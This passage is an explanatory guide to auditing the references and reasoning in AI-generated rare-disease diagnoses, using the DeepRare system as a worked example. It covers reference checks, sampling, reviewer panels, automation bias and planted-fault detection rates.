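# How clinicians check the evidence and reasoning behind AI diagnoses

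## What a cited AI diagnosis contains and what a reviewer can check

A cited AI diagnosis is a diagnosis suggested by a computer program, with a written explanation and a list of references. The program takes in a description of a patient (symptoms, laboratory findings, sometimes genetic data) and returns a few candidate diseases, with the most likely first. The written explanation that links the patient's findings to a disease is called a reasoning chain. A reference is any source the explanation cites, such as a journal article, a database entry, a web page or the record of an earlier patient. To audit the output, clinicians read the references and judge whether the explanation is sound.

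When a clinician receives an AI's suggestion, nobody knows the true diagnosis. A genetic test may be weeks away, and the references are the only part of the output the clinician can check immediately. It is doubtful that busy clinicians do so. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to score and rank analyses of clinical cases, some by AI models and some by other physicians. They cite earlier research suggesting that physicians who think highly of a model may accept its output without evaluating it critically, and they observe that physicians weigh the reasoning as well as the final answer. It is therefore quite plausible that a tidy explanation with numbered references raises confidence in a diagnosis even when nobody has opened the references.

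### Language models and retrieval

These programs run on large language models. Developers build such a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts well how a passage of text continues. The model then answers a question by producing a likely continuation, piece by piece. What it has learned about diseases is stored in those numbers, not in a collection of documents. It can therefore produce a well-formed reference, with authors, title and journal, to a paper that doesn't exist, because the form of a reference is easy to predict and the prediction process doesn't check whether the paper is real.

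Retrieval is the usual remedy. Before the model answers, a search program fetches documents and adds their text to the model's input, so that the answer can draw on them and cite them. This makes real references more likely but does not guarantee better diagnoses. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepRare, which adds further steps to the model's process, and compared it with simpler approaches on seven public datasets. On average, the language model DeepSeek-V3 put the correct disease first in 27.11% of cases alone and 31.31% with retrieval, while DeepRare did so in 57.18%. The gain from retrieval alone came entirely from one dataset of 40 cases, where the score rose from 5% to 42.5%. Scores fell on four of the other six datasets, and the average across those six fell from 30.8% to 29.5%.

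Accuracy depends heavily on what the search program fetches. When Zhao and colleagues gave another model, GPT-4o, the records of similar earlier patients and nothing else, its score on that 40-case dataset rose from 2.5% to 62.5%. Its score on a set of 88 outpatients from Hannover did not change. The researchers attribute the difference to their case bank, which held close matches for the first group of patients but few for the second.

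### How DeepRare produces its references

A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and its partner hospitals built DeepRare, and *Nature* published the study on 18 February 2026. One language model (DeepSeek-V3 by default) coordinates smaller programs that do the searching. DeepRare accepts patient findings as free text, raw genetic data, or terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormalities.

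The system first takes the top five pages from a general search engine, then queries medical sources such as PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers; Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases; and OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders. A separate program searches 67,795 earlier cases for similar patients. Two older diagnostic tools and a language model working without sources add suggestions. The coordinating model uses all of these results to make a tentative diagnosis, which lists five rare diseases, each with two or three sentences of reasoning and numbered citations. If the input includes genetic data, a tool called Exomiser ranks the patient's gene variants and the model revises its list.

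In a self-check, the system then looks up the candidate diseases, fetches more material on them, and instructs the model to label each one correct or incorrect for this patient, with reasons. If the model labels every candidate incorrect, the system searches again at greater depth. Otherwise, the model writes the final explanation, with three or four sentences on each disease and a reference list. Each reference should have a source type, a short summary and, for articles, a link. Finally, the system automatically removes links that do not open.

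A smaller model (GPT-4o-mini by default) summarizes each web page, and the coordinating model receives only the summary. A model also writes the summaries in the final reference list, so a reviewer who reads only those is comparing one piece of generated text with another. The coordinating model is told not to invent references but also to provide as many as possible. Some of the "references" in DeepRare's published outputs are suggestions from the language model or the older tools, which the system fed back in and then cited, so they are not independent evidence.

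### The parts of one published output

Zhao and colleagues print part of one output as an example. Its top-ranked diagnosis is vitamin B12-responsive methylmalonic acidemia (cblA/cblB type). In this inherited disorder, the body fails to turn vitamin B12 into the helper molecule (cofactor) that the enzyme methylmalonyl-CoA mutase needs, and methylmalonic acid builds up in the blood. The second-ranked diagnosis is simply methylmalonic acidemia, the broader group that includes the first.

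The explanation includes the patient's findings: methylmalonic acid in the blood, high ammonia, excess acid (metabolic acidosis), severe symptoms early in life, intellectual disability, delayed motor development and weak muscle tone (hypotonia). It also makes several claims, each a single statement that a reviewer can check separately. One is that the blood findings and the early severe symptoms are hallmarks of the disease. Another is that the disease is caused by defects in the mutase enzyme or in "its cofactor, vitamin B12". Citations to references 1 and 2 follow these two claims. Another claim, that the intellectual disability, motor delay and hypotonia fit the neurological side of the disease, cites reference 3.

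Reference 1 is an Orphanet page on the disease, and reference 2 is OMIM entry 251100. Reference 3 is a "similar case" with no link. Each reference comes with about a sentence on what the source contains and how it relates to the patient.

### Five questions about the same output

A reviewer of a cited AI diagnosis can ask whether the diagnosis is right, whether each reference exists, whether each reference supports the claim that cites it, whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer. Each question needs its own kind of evidence.

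A reviewer can determine whether the system was right only by comparing its answer with a confirmed diagnosis, meaning one that the evaluators accept as true based on evidence such as a genetic test. The published sample doesn't include a confirmed diagnosis, and the references don't provide one.

A reviewer can more easily check whether a cited source exists. MedGen's *Vitamin B12-responsive methylmalonic acidemia*, a page in the genetics database of the US National Institutes of Health, gives the same disease name and Orphanet number as reference 1, and OMIM's *METHYLMALONIC ACIDURIA, cblA TYPE; MACA* is the entry behind reference 2. A reviewer without access to DeepRare's case bank has to take the similar case on trust. An in-text citation may also have no matching entry in the reference list. In another output that Zhao and colleagues print, for a newborn with high ammonia, the citations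 go up to number 15 but the reference list ends at 11.

A source supports a claim if, read by itself, it gives good reason to accept the claim. The sample's claims are unevenly supported. OMIM lists the methylmalonic acid, high ammonia and acidosis as features of the disease, so the claim about hallmarks is supported. The claim about the cause is half right. Mutations in a gene for making the cofactor cause cblA disease, whereas mutations in the gene for the enzyme cause a different disease, which has its own OMIM entry and generally does not respond to vitamin B12. A lenient reviewer might still accept the sentence because the cblA entry lists reduced enzyme activity among the laboratory findings, but a strict reviewer would not. The neurological claim is true of the disease but has the wrong reference. The summary of the similar case mentions only the acid, the ammonia and the acidosis.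 The OMIM entry lists hypotonia and developmental delay, and MedGen's definition includes hypotonia and intellectual deficit.

Even if every reference passed, the conclusion here probably goes further than the evidence supports. OMIM summarises a series of 45 patients by Matsui and colleagues, some with a defective enzyme and some with a defect in making the cofactor (cblA or cblB). All of them had methylmalonic acid in the blood, and most had acidosis and high ammonia. The groups differed in their response to treatment. Most cblA patients and nearly half of the cblB patients responded to vitamin B12, but none of those with a defective enzyme did. The printed explanation mentions neither a trial of vitamin B12 nor a genetic test. Base rates don't support the conclusion either, since *Isolated Methylmalonic Acidemia*, a chapter in the clinical reference GeneReviews, gives the infantile form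 that does not respond to B12 as the most common. The evidence in the output is good for methylmalonic acidemia, DeepRare's second choice, but much weaker for the subtype it ranked first.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the five to judge because a clinician cannot tell from the output whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its diagnosis. A model might choose a disease because one of the older tools suggested it, then write an explanation based on textbook features. This is possible in DeepRare because the system fixes its list of diseases during the self-check and writes the final explanation afterwards. Researchers have to experiment on the model to find out whether it happens.

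Published summaries sometimes present a check of the references as a check of the reasoning. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), reports 95.4% agreement from expert review of DeepRare's reasoning chains, "confirming their validity and traceability". The physicians behind that figure marked a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the model's final diagnosis. The figure therefore doesn't measure whether the diagnosis followed from the evidence.

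### Right diagnoses, wrong diagnoses and their references

A diagnosis can be correct even if its references are poor, or wrong even if they are good. In the table below, the upper row assumes that the patient in the sample really has cblA disease. The lower row uses two of the failures that Zhao and colleagues describe.

| | References support the claims | References do not support the claims |
|---|---|---|
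| **Diagnosis right** | The OMIM entry lists the acidosis and high ammonia for which the explanation cites it. | The summary of the similar case mentions none of the neurological findings for which the explanation cites it. |
| **Diagnosis wrong** | The patient had mitochondrial complex IV deficiency. DeepRare put methylmalonic acidemia first and cited Orphanet and OMIM entries that do describe methylmalonic acidemia. | The patient had hypophosphatasia, a metabolic bone disease. DeepRare put primary Sjögren syndrome, an autoimmune disease, first and cited papers on population policy and head and neck cancer. |

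Anyone who looks at the hypophosphatasia output's reference list will see that something is wrong. The complex IV output is more dangerous because a clinician who opens its links will find sound accounts of a disease with hypotonia and death in infancy, which match the patient's case, and may well stop checking there. The patient's recorded findings did not include methylmalonic acid. They did include dicarboxylic aciduria, a urine abnormality that was a secondary effect of the true disease, and the researchers thought the model gave it too much weight.

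Sometimes even careful reading would not reveal a wrong diagnosis. DeepRare ranked Cornelia de Lange syndrome first for a patient with a disorder of the CTCF gene. The two conditions look very similar, and the researchers said that only molecular testing could have identified the correct one.

### Recall@k

Evaluators usually report the correctness of ranked diagnoses as Recall@k, the share of cases in which the confirmed diagnosis is among the system's first k suggestions:

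Recall@k = (number of cases with the confirmed diagnosis at rank k or better) ÷ (number of all cases)

In four successful cases from the supplement to the DeepRare paper, the confirmed diagnosis ranked first for a patient with optic atrophy and one with a hormonal disorder, second for one with a kidney disorder, and third for one with Coffin–Siris syndrome. For these four cases, Recall@1 is therefore 2/4, or 50%, Recall@2 is 75% and Recall@3 is 100%. Adding the hypophosphatasia patient, whose disease is not among the five suggestions, lowers Recall@1 to 40% and both Recall@3 and Recall@5 to 80%.

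DeepRare's average across the seven public datasets was 57.18% for Recall@1, 65.25% for Recall@3 and 67.49% for Recall@5. These averages weight every dataset equally, although the datasets range from 40 cases to 2,283. Weighting every patient equally lowers Recall@5 to about 55%, which means that all five suggestions were wrong for nearly half of the patients. The system is designed to supply an explanation and references for wrong suggestions as well as right ones.

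The score also depends on what counts as a match. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the disease names and return the rank. The confirmed diagnosis for the optic atrophy patient is a list of five related disorders, which makes a match easier to score. In the methylmalonic acidemia sample, if the patient turned out to have the enzyme defect, the evaluators would have to decide whether the broader answer in second place, "methylmalonic acidemia", was correct.

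## Choosing the cases and the reviewers

An audit team has to decide which outputs to review, who should review them and what the reviewers will see. These decisions all affect the final score, and published studies offer limited guidance on them. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review by Yang and Ko published in August 2026, covers 71 studies in which people rated medical language models' answers. Of these, 26 concerned clinical work and 45 concerned health information for patients and the public. Only ten of the 71 judged whether the evidence or sources behind an answer were valid, and five didn't define the qualities they rated. Yang and Ko did not grade the studies' quality, so their review describes common practice, which is not necessarily good practice. They also excluded studies whose main purpose was to develop a system, so the review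 omits developers' own validations, such as DeepRare's.

Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* and proposed a general procedure called QUEST. It has three phases, starting with planning, then implementation and adjudication, then scoring and review. The name stands for its five principles: quality of information; understanding and reasoning; expression style and persona; safety and possible harm; and trust and confidence. Tam and colleagues list 17 dimensions under these principles, such as accuracy, currency and bias, with definitions and sample questions.

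QUEST is a useful planning checklist, but an audit of references needs sharper definitions. Tam and colleagues define reasoning as the model's capability "to apply logical processing to generate the response", which is a matter of faithfulness that reviewers can't judge from the output. QUEST lists a Likert scale (a numbered rating such as 1 to 5) for most dimensions, but a record of presence or absence for logical errors and currency. At least 24 of the studies that Yang and Ko collected used a five-point scale, and only two used a validated instrument alone. Recording presence or absence is probably better for references, because a rating of 4 out of 5 for a whole explanation doesn't identify which reference failed.

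### Which cases to review

The simplest choice is a random sample of everything the system produced, either in a hospital over some months or on a set of test cases. Every output has the same chance of selection, so the score estimates how good the outputs are in ordinary use. The team should draw the sample before anyone reads the outputs. It should also keep outputs that lack references or broke off halfway, since dropping them would inflate the score.

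A random sample can leave too few cases in a group the team wants to study. Judging by DeepRare's average Recall@1 and Recall@5, for example, the confirmed diagnosis ranked second to fifth in only about 10% of cases. To learn more about these near misses, the team can stratify the sample by sorting the outputs into groups and drawing a chosen number at random from each. The table compares the two designs for 200 cases, assuming that reviewers check only the references for the top-ranked diagnosis. The figures in the last column are invented for illustration.

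| Rank of the confirmed diagnosis | Share of all output | Random sample | Stratified sample | Outputs with sound references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.2% | 114 | 70 | 95% |
| Second to fifth | 10.3% | 21 | 60 | 85% |
| Not among the five | 32.5% | 65 | 70 | 75% |

With 21 near misses, the estimate for that group would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. With 60, the margin would shrink to about 9. However, the stratified sample no longer has the proportions of the real output, and simply pooling its 200 cases would give a score of 85%. To estimate the score for all output, the team has to weight each group by its share:

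0.572 × 95% + 0.103 × 85% + 0.325 × 75% ≈ 87%

A team that reviewed only the successes would report that 95% had sound references. But a clinician with a new patient doesn't know whether the system is right, and wants to know how much sound references should raise confidence in the diagnosis. The successes alone aren't enough to calculate this, because it also depends on how often wrong diagnoses have sound references. In this example, about 54% of all outputs have sound references and a correct first diagnosis, and about 33% have sound references and a wrong one. When the references are sound, the first diagnosis is therefore correct in 54 out of 87 cases, or 62%, compared with 57% before anyone checked the references.

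Sampling only failures is the right way to find out how a system goes wrong, because reviewers see the most failures in the time they have. But such a sample can't show whether correct outputs share the features found in the failures. Suppose that 80% of the wrong outputs rely on a single database. This would be a warning sign only if the correct outputs did so less often.

Stratifying cases by whether the AI's diagnosis is correct also requires a confirmed diagnosis for every patient. Many hospital patients won't have one, and those who do are not typical, because they have diseases that existing tests can detect. When a patient has no confirmed diagnosis, reviewers can still check whether the AI's references exist and support its claims. It makes sense to group these patients and report their results separately.

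The public datasets used to test DeepRare differ so much in size that a random draw from the pooled cases would include few or none from the smallest. A team that cares about each patient population should draw from every dataset and state the weights it used to combine them.

### Who should review them

Most published evaluations use a small group of clinicians from one specialty, as did 51 of the 71 studies in Yang and Ko's review. At least 47 studies had five reviewers or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. Five studies used clinicians from several specialties. In the clinical studies, researchers most often criticised their own methods for the subjectivity of human judgement, followed by the small number of reviewers.

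Reasonable evidence supports choosing specialists, preferably senior ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often than others. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience reduced the effect considerably but did not eliminate it.

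Subject knowledge also matters when reviewers check references. In the DeepRare output for methylmalonic acidemia, one sentence did not clearly distinguish a defect in an enzyme from a defect in making its cofactor. A metabolic specialist would probably notice this, but a general physician might find the sentence reasonable.

But specialists' knowledge can cause them to miss bad references. A specialist who knows that a disease causes weak muscle tone may accept a reference for that claim without noticing that the source never mentions it. One safeguard is to make reviewers copy out the passage that supports each claim before they can accept the reference.

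Some tasks don't need a specialist. A librarian or trained assistant can check whether a reference exists, often faster than a physician can. Generalists are the right reviewers if a hospital wants to know whether its generalists would notice a bad reference. For rare diseases, no panel of practical size can include an expert on every condition, so the team will usually have to assign cases by organ system and record how well each reviewer knows the disease.

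Reviewers should be independent of the developers to avoid ordinary conflicts of interest. A reviewer who helped to build the system, or whose hospital did, may give it the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases, which are common when reviewers judge whether a source "supports" a claim. Developers still have a role in an audit, since they know how the system retrieves its documents and can explain a puzzling citation. They can do this in writing after the reviewers have recorded their judgements. An independent team should also choose the cases and decide whether to publish, because independent reviewers can do little about a sample that the developers picked.

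Reviewers should preferably not know which system they are reviewing. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a 2026 study, five experts, each with at least 15 years in their field, rated five language models' answers about bone stress injuries under a scheme derived from QUEST. To hide which model had written which answer, the researchers standardized the format, cut the models' typical opening and closing phrases, and removed the reference lists. Auditors who are checking references need to keep those lists, but they can convert all references to one citation style and mix in outputs from other systems. An unusual source, such as a private bank of earlier cases, may still reveal which system it is.

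### How many reviewers for each case

The number of reviewers on a panel can differ from the number who read each case. If six reviewers divide the cases among themselves, only one person reads each case. That is risky because even experts disagree. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, cites work by Kim and colleagues in which evaluators reached only moderate agreement on the type of a hallucination (a false or invented statement by a model) and on its clinical risk.

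A second or third reader helps only if the team combines the judgements sensibly. Suppose that each reviewer misses 40% of faults, independently of the others. If three people read each case and the majority decides, the panel still misses a fault whenever at least two of them do:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 35%

If three reviewers each miss 40% of faults and decide by majority vote, together they miss about 35%, which is hardly better than one reviewer. If a single objection is instead enough to send the reference to an adjudicator, they miss a fault only when all three overlook it, which happens about 6% of the time (0.4³). Two reviewers under the same rule would miss 16%. The rule also produces more false alarms. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of sound references, about 27% of sound references will go to the adjudicator. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult faults,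 so the real gain will be smaller than these figures suggest. Still, for an audit that aims to find faults, two independent reviewers and an adjudicator seem a better use of money than three reviewers and a vote.

### What the reviewers should see

A reviewer can read the cited source or only the model's summary of it. Reading only the summary saves a great deal of time, but the reviewer can't see some faults that way. If the model has misread a paper, its summary will probably repeat the error, and the claim will appear to have support.

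*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a study in which 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each assessed four medical abstracts. GPT-5 wrote all the abstracts, and half made intentionally false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians said they would act on 31 of the 40 true ones (78%) and 23 of the 40 false ones (58%). They gave true and false abstracts similar scores for accuracy, precision and structure. Yesil concludes that the doctors fell for false abstracts almost as often as they accepted true ones. That slightly overstates the result, given the 20-point gap, but with only 80 ratings, the data are also compatible with the doctors having no ability to tell true abstracts from false ones.

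These physicians were answering a survey about their intentions, not auditing references. An auditor who opens the original paper has information they lacked and should do better, but one who reads only a generated summary is in much the same position as they were, even if paid and given uninterrupted time. Reviewers should therefore see the full source by default. The team should save a copy of each web page as it was when the system cited it, because pages change. If a reviewer can access only a paper's abstract, the team should record that.

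According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check, so reviewers who have to get past a journal's paywall themselves will probably accept more references without checking them. Sun and Sun (2026), who studied disagreements between a clinician and a language model, recommend that interfaces separate retrieved evidence from the model's inferences and label each link by the kind of source behind it. In an audit, this could mean placing each claim beside the cited document and hiding the model's summary until the reviewer has made a judgement.

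The order in which reviewers see the case and the AI's output can also influence them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Experienced reviewers are presumably less impressionable, but letting them think about the patient first takes little effort. *A Novel Approach to Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis via CT Imaging* used this order. Three radiologists and three gynecologic oncologists examined CT scans, described what they saw and recorded a diagnosis before they received GPT-4o's report. They then rated the report for inappropriate content, missing content and possible harm.

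The team must also decide when to reveal the confirmed diagnosis. If reviewers never see it, they judge the output as a clinician would have to, without knowing how the case ended. Their verdicts show how persuasive the references for a wrong diagnosis are, but they may not recognize what went wrong. For example, when DeepRare wrongly diagnosed methylmalonic acidemia, it gave too much weight to one urine finding. That error is much easier to see after learning that the patient had a different disorder.

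Reviewers who see the confirmed diagnosis from the start can work faster and explain errors better. But they may also judge the references by whether the AI's diagnosis was correct, excusing a weak source if it was and finding fault with a decent source if it wasn't. Their scores then reflect the correctness of the diagnosis as well as the quality of the references.

A two-pass design avoids most hindsight bias. In the first pass, reviewers judge the references and the reasoning without the confirmed diagnosis, and the software locks their answers. In the second, they learn the diagnosis and may add comments or propose changes, which the software stores separately. The reference score comes from the first pass and the explanation of any failure from the second. The number of changed judgements indicates how much hindsight would have influenced the score. The extra pass takes time, so a team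 with a small budget might use it only for wrong diagnoses and a comparison group of correct ones. Without the comparison group, reviewers would soon guess that a second pass meant the diagnosis was wrong.

### How often clinicians miss faults

The discussion so far assumes that reviewers notice most of the faults in the cases they review. Experiments on physicians who use AI give reason to doubt this, although none of them was an audit.

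The most rigorous evidence comes from a randomized trial that *NEJM AI* published in April 2026. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group named the correct diagnosis as its first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with unaltered advice. Three physicians who did not know who was in which group scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning, giving the first group 73.3% and the second 84.9%.

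The averages understate the effect of the altered advice because they include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the whole loss in first-choice accuracy occurred in the three cases with altered advice, the loss in those cases was about 29 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

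The 76%, though, does not measure how often physicians detected faults, because a physician could notice an error and still misdiagnose the patient, or reach the right diagnosis without reading the advice. The physicians were also diagnosing patients under time pressure, with the AI as an optional aid, whereas an auditor's whole task is to find faults in the output, with no credit for finishing quickly. The finding that training alone is not a sufficient safeguard does carry over to an audit. Because both groups had received training, the trial can't show that training is useless, as some commentary on it suggests.

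Clinicians did much worse on a more direct test of detection. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports on a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether junior clinicians could identify hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. Detection did not improve when the clinical stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and Ashoo cautions against applying the result to experienced physicians. A paid specialist with the sources open and no patient waiting should find far more, though how much more is uncertain. The finding about stakes suggests that telling reviewers how important their work is won't be enough to improve detection.

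*How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?* reports more reassuring evidence. The study, of doctors and a decision support tool in a physical intensive care simulation centre, concluded that doctors would stop most unsafe AI recommendations. An unsafe treatment is perhaps easier to recognize than a misleading citation, since a doctor can compare it with familiar practice without looking anything up.

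Incentives also differ between routine care and an audit. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) argues that hospitals can't rely on a supervising clinician as a failsafe. In his example, an AI tool flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious, but the clinician thinks it is a harmless cyst. Overriding the tool means documenting and justifying the decision, while accepting its result is easier. A reviewer in an audit has no patient to worry about, but a badly designed form can recreate the same imbalance. If rejecting a reference takes a paragraph of explanation and accepting it takes one click, tired reviewers will accept too many. Both judgements should take about the same effort.

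On-screen cues can make people more careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for every case, a numeric rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average verdict of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such cues might help in everyday care, but in an audit the score would partly reflect the judgement of the three models, and reviewers might check less carefully whenever the light was green.

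### Planting known faults

Nobody can predict how many faults a given panel will miss, so it is best to measure this during the audit. The team plants known faults among the items and counts how many each reviewer finds. The two trials with altered advice used the same basic method, but they measured how the faults affected diagnoses, whereas an audit needs to measure whether reviewers detect them.

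Somebody outside the panel takes outputs whose references two people have already checked thoroughly and makes one change to each. In the methylmalonic acidemia output, for example, they could replace the OMIM entry for cblA disease with the entry for the enzyme defect, which has a similar name and many of the same symptoms. They could also invent a paper in a real journal, point a link at a different article by the same authors, or attach a true claim to a real source that doesn't contain it. The altered outputs must look exactly like the rest, and should come from past cases so that no false information can reach a patient's record.

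For each reviewer, the calculation is simple:

Detection rate = planted faults the reviewer flags for the right reason ÷ planted faults the reviewer receives

The reviewer has to object for the right reason. Someone who objects to an invented paper because it is too old has missed the fault, which is that the paper doesn't exist. The team should also include outputs it knows are sound and count how often the reviewer objects to them. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would appear perfect.

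A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 planted faults has a detection rate of 80%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Twenty faults are enough to identify a reviewer who misses most of them, but not to distinguish a good reviewer from a very good one. Each type of fault also needs its own count. Someone might find all ten invented papers but only two of ten real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for, and the combined rate of 60% would not show that difference.

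The planted faults should be realistic, because crude ones are easy to find and make the panel look better than it is. Genuine faults from a pilot round are therefore preferable to invented ones, although they over-represent the kinds of fault that somebody has already detected. In the mammography experiment, the first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility, and the wrong ones came later. Reviewers who see a long run of good references at the start of an audit may become just as trusting, so the team should spread the planted faults over the whole period.

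Reviewers should know that some items contain planted faults, but not how many or which ones. Keeping the faults secret would be hard and might damage relations with the panel. Telling reviewers will probably make them more alert, which is useful as long as the planted faults appear throughout the audit, so that reviewers are also more alert when checking the real items. However, the detection rate will then describe this panel in this audit and be only weak evidence of how well clinicians on a ward detect faults.

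The team removes the planted items before calculating the reference score, and can then use the detection rates to correct the score for missed faults. It should also decide what to do about a reviewer who does badly before it sees the results, because otherwise it will be tempted to keep the reviewers whose scores it likes. A reasonable rule is that a colleague rereads all of a reviewer's cases if that reviewer's detection rate falls below a stated level, such as 50%.

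## Checking that each reference exists and is the work named

Before anyone reads a source closely, an audit team can determine whether the cited work exists and whether the link or identifier leads to it. A reference is fabricated if the work or web page does not exist. It is misattributed if its link or identifier leads to a real work other than the one described. Non-clinicians can do most of this checking with software, so clinicians can spend their time on the references that pass.

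The checker first has to match each citation in the text to its entry in the reference list. This can reveal faults that reading the list alone would miss. In the DeepRare output that Zhao and colleagues print for a newborn with high ammonia, some citation numbers run past the end of the list, and others point to entries about the wrong disease. Citations 8 and 9 follow claims about maple syrup urine disease, but their entries are about methylmalonic acidemia. Citations 10 and 11 follow claims about methylmalonic acidemia, but their entries are about propionic acidemia.

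### From the link to the work

The rest of the check has five steps. Each finds faults that the steps before it let through.

| Step | Faults it finds | Faults it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Is the link well formed? | Garbled or incomplete addresses | Invented addresses in the right format |
| Does the page load? | Dead links and many invented ones | Pages about something else |
| Does the DOI or PubMed number resolve? | Identifiers that nobody has issued | Real identifiers that belong to another work |
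| Do the title, authors and year match? | Misattributed references and most fabricated ones | Real works that do not support the claim |
| Is the work retracted or superseded? | Withdrawn and outdated works | Unsound works that nobody has retracted |

A well-formed link has a scheme, such as "https", and a host name, which identifies the server. Even the placeholder links in the DeepRare paper's overview diagram would pass this test. One of them is the address of *Nature*'s website followed by "xx".

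A link can work and still lead to the wrong page. DeepRare's sample output on methylmalonic acidemia links to Orphanet's page 28 and OMIM entry 251100. The enzyme defect, which has a similar name but a different treatment, has Orphanet number 27 and OMIM entry 251000. In either database, one wrong digit would take the reader to the wrong disease's page.

Journal articles usually have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that the publisher registers, and often a PubMed number. Publishers choose their own DOI codes, so an invented DOI usually leads nowhere unless it happens to follow a publisher's numbering pattern. PubMed, however, assigns its numbers roughly in sequence and has used most of those below about 40 million, so an invented eight-digit number that starts with 1, 2 or 3 will very probably open a real article on a random subject.

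Comparing the title, authors and year matters most, because only this step tests whether the work is the one named. The comparison needs to allow for small differences, since reference lists abbreviate titles and a paper's year can change between versions. DeepRare's paper, for example, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, counted a paper as hallucinated if any two of the title, first author and year were wrong. That rule allows for a wrong year, but a reference with correct details and another paper's PubMed number would also pass, so an audit needs to compare the identifier as well.

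If the identifier fails or leads elsewhere, the checker should search for the title. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, used software to do this in an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, leaving out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a news report from an infectious disease centre in Minnesota, the software searched for the remaining suspect references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated, and one that existed but had the wrong identifier counted as a reference error. The system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged was flagged wrongly. A person should therefore confirm each suspected fabrication before the team records it.

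Google Scholar also lists works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, so a fabricated paper can appear there once somebody has cited it. A listing without an abstract, a publisher's page or a library record is therefore not enough to show that a work exists. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports the audit's finding that one in 2,828 papers cited a nonexistent paper in 2023, and about one in 277 did so in the first seven weeks of 2026.

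A reference with an invented title and a real article's PubMed number fits both definitions, because the title is fabricated and the number is misattributed. Under the rule that Topaz and colleagues used, it counts as fabricated because of its title. This seems right for an audit of diagnoses, because clinicians can't read a paper that doesn't exist, whereas if the described paper is real, the checker can find it, correct the identifier and pass it to the clinicians, who may well find that it supports the claim. The wrong identifier should stay on record even after the correction, since a clinician on a ward would have opened the wrong article.

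The last step is to check whether the paper has been retracted. Journals retract papers because of serious errors or misconduct, but the papers usually remain online and their identifiers keep working. PubMed puts a notice on the record of a retracted paper. A checker who opens a copy on another website may not see a notice, so it is safer to look up the PubMed record or search the retraction database that Crossref distributes. The team should note the date of any retraction, because a system isn't at fault for citing a paper that was retracted later.

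Superseded works are harder to find because there is often no notice that they have been replaced. Guidelines have new editions, databases revise their entries, and preprints change. An earlier preprint of the DeepRare paper gives a Recall@1 of 70.6% for patients at Xinhua Hospital with genetic data, compared with 53.2% for the older tool Exomiser. A later version with the same title gives 69.1% for DeepRare and 55.9% for Exomiser. A reviewer who checked a citation for the 70.6% figure against the later version would think the figure was wrong, even though it matches the earlier one. A saved copy of what the system retrieved would show which version it used.

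### DeepRare's automatic link check

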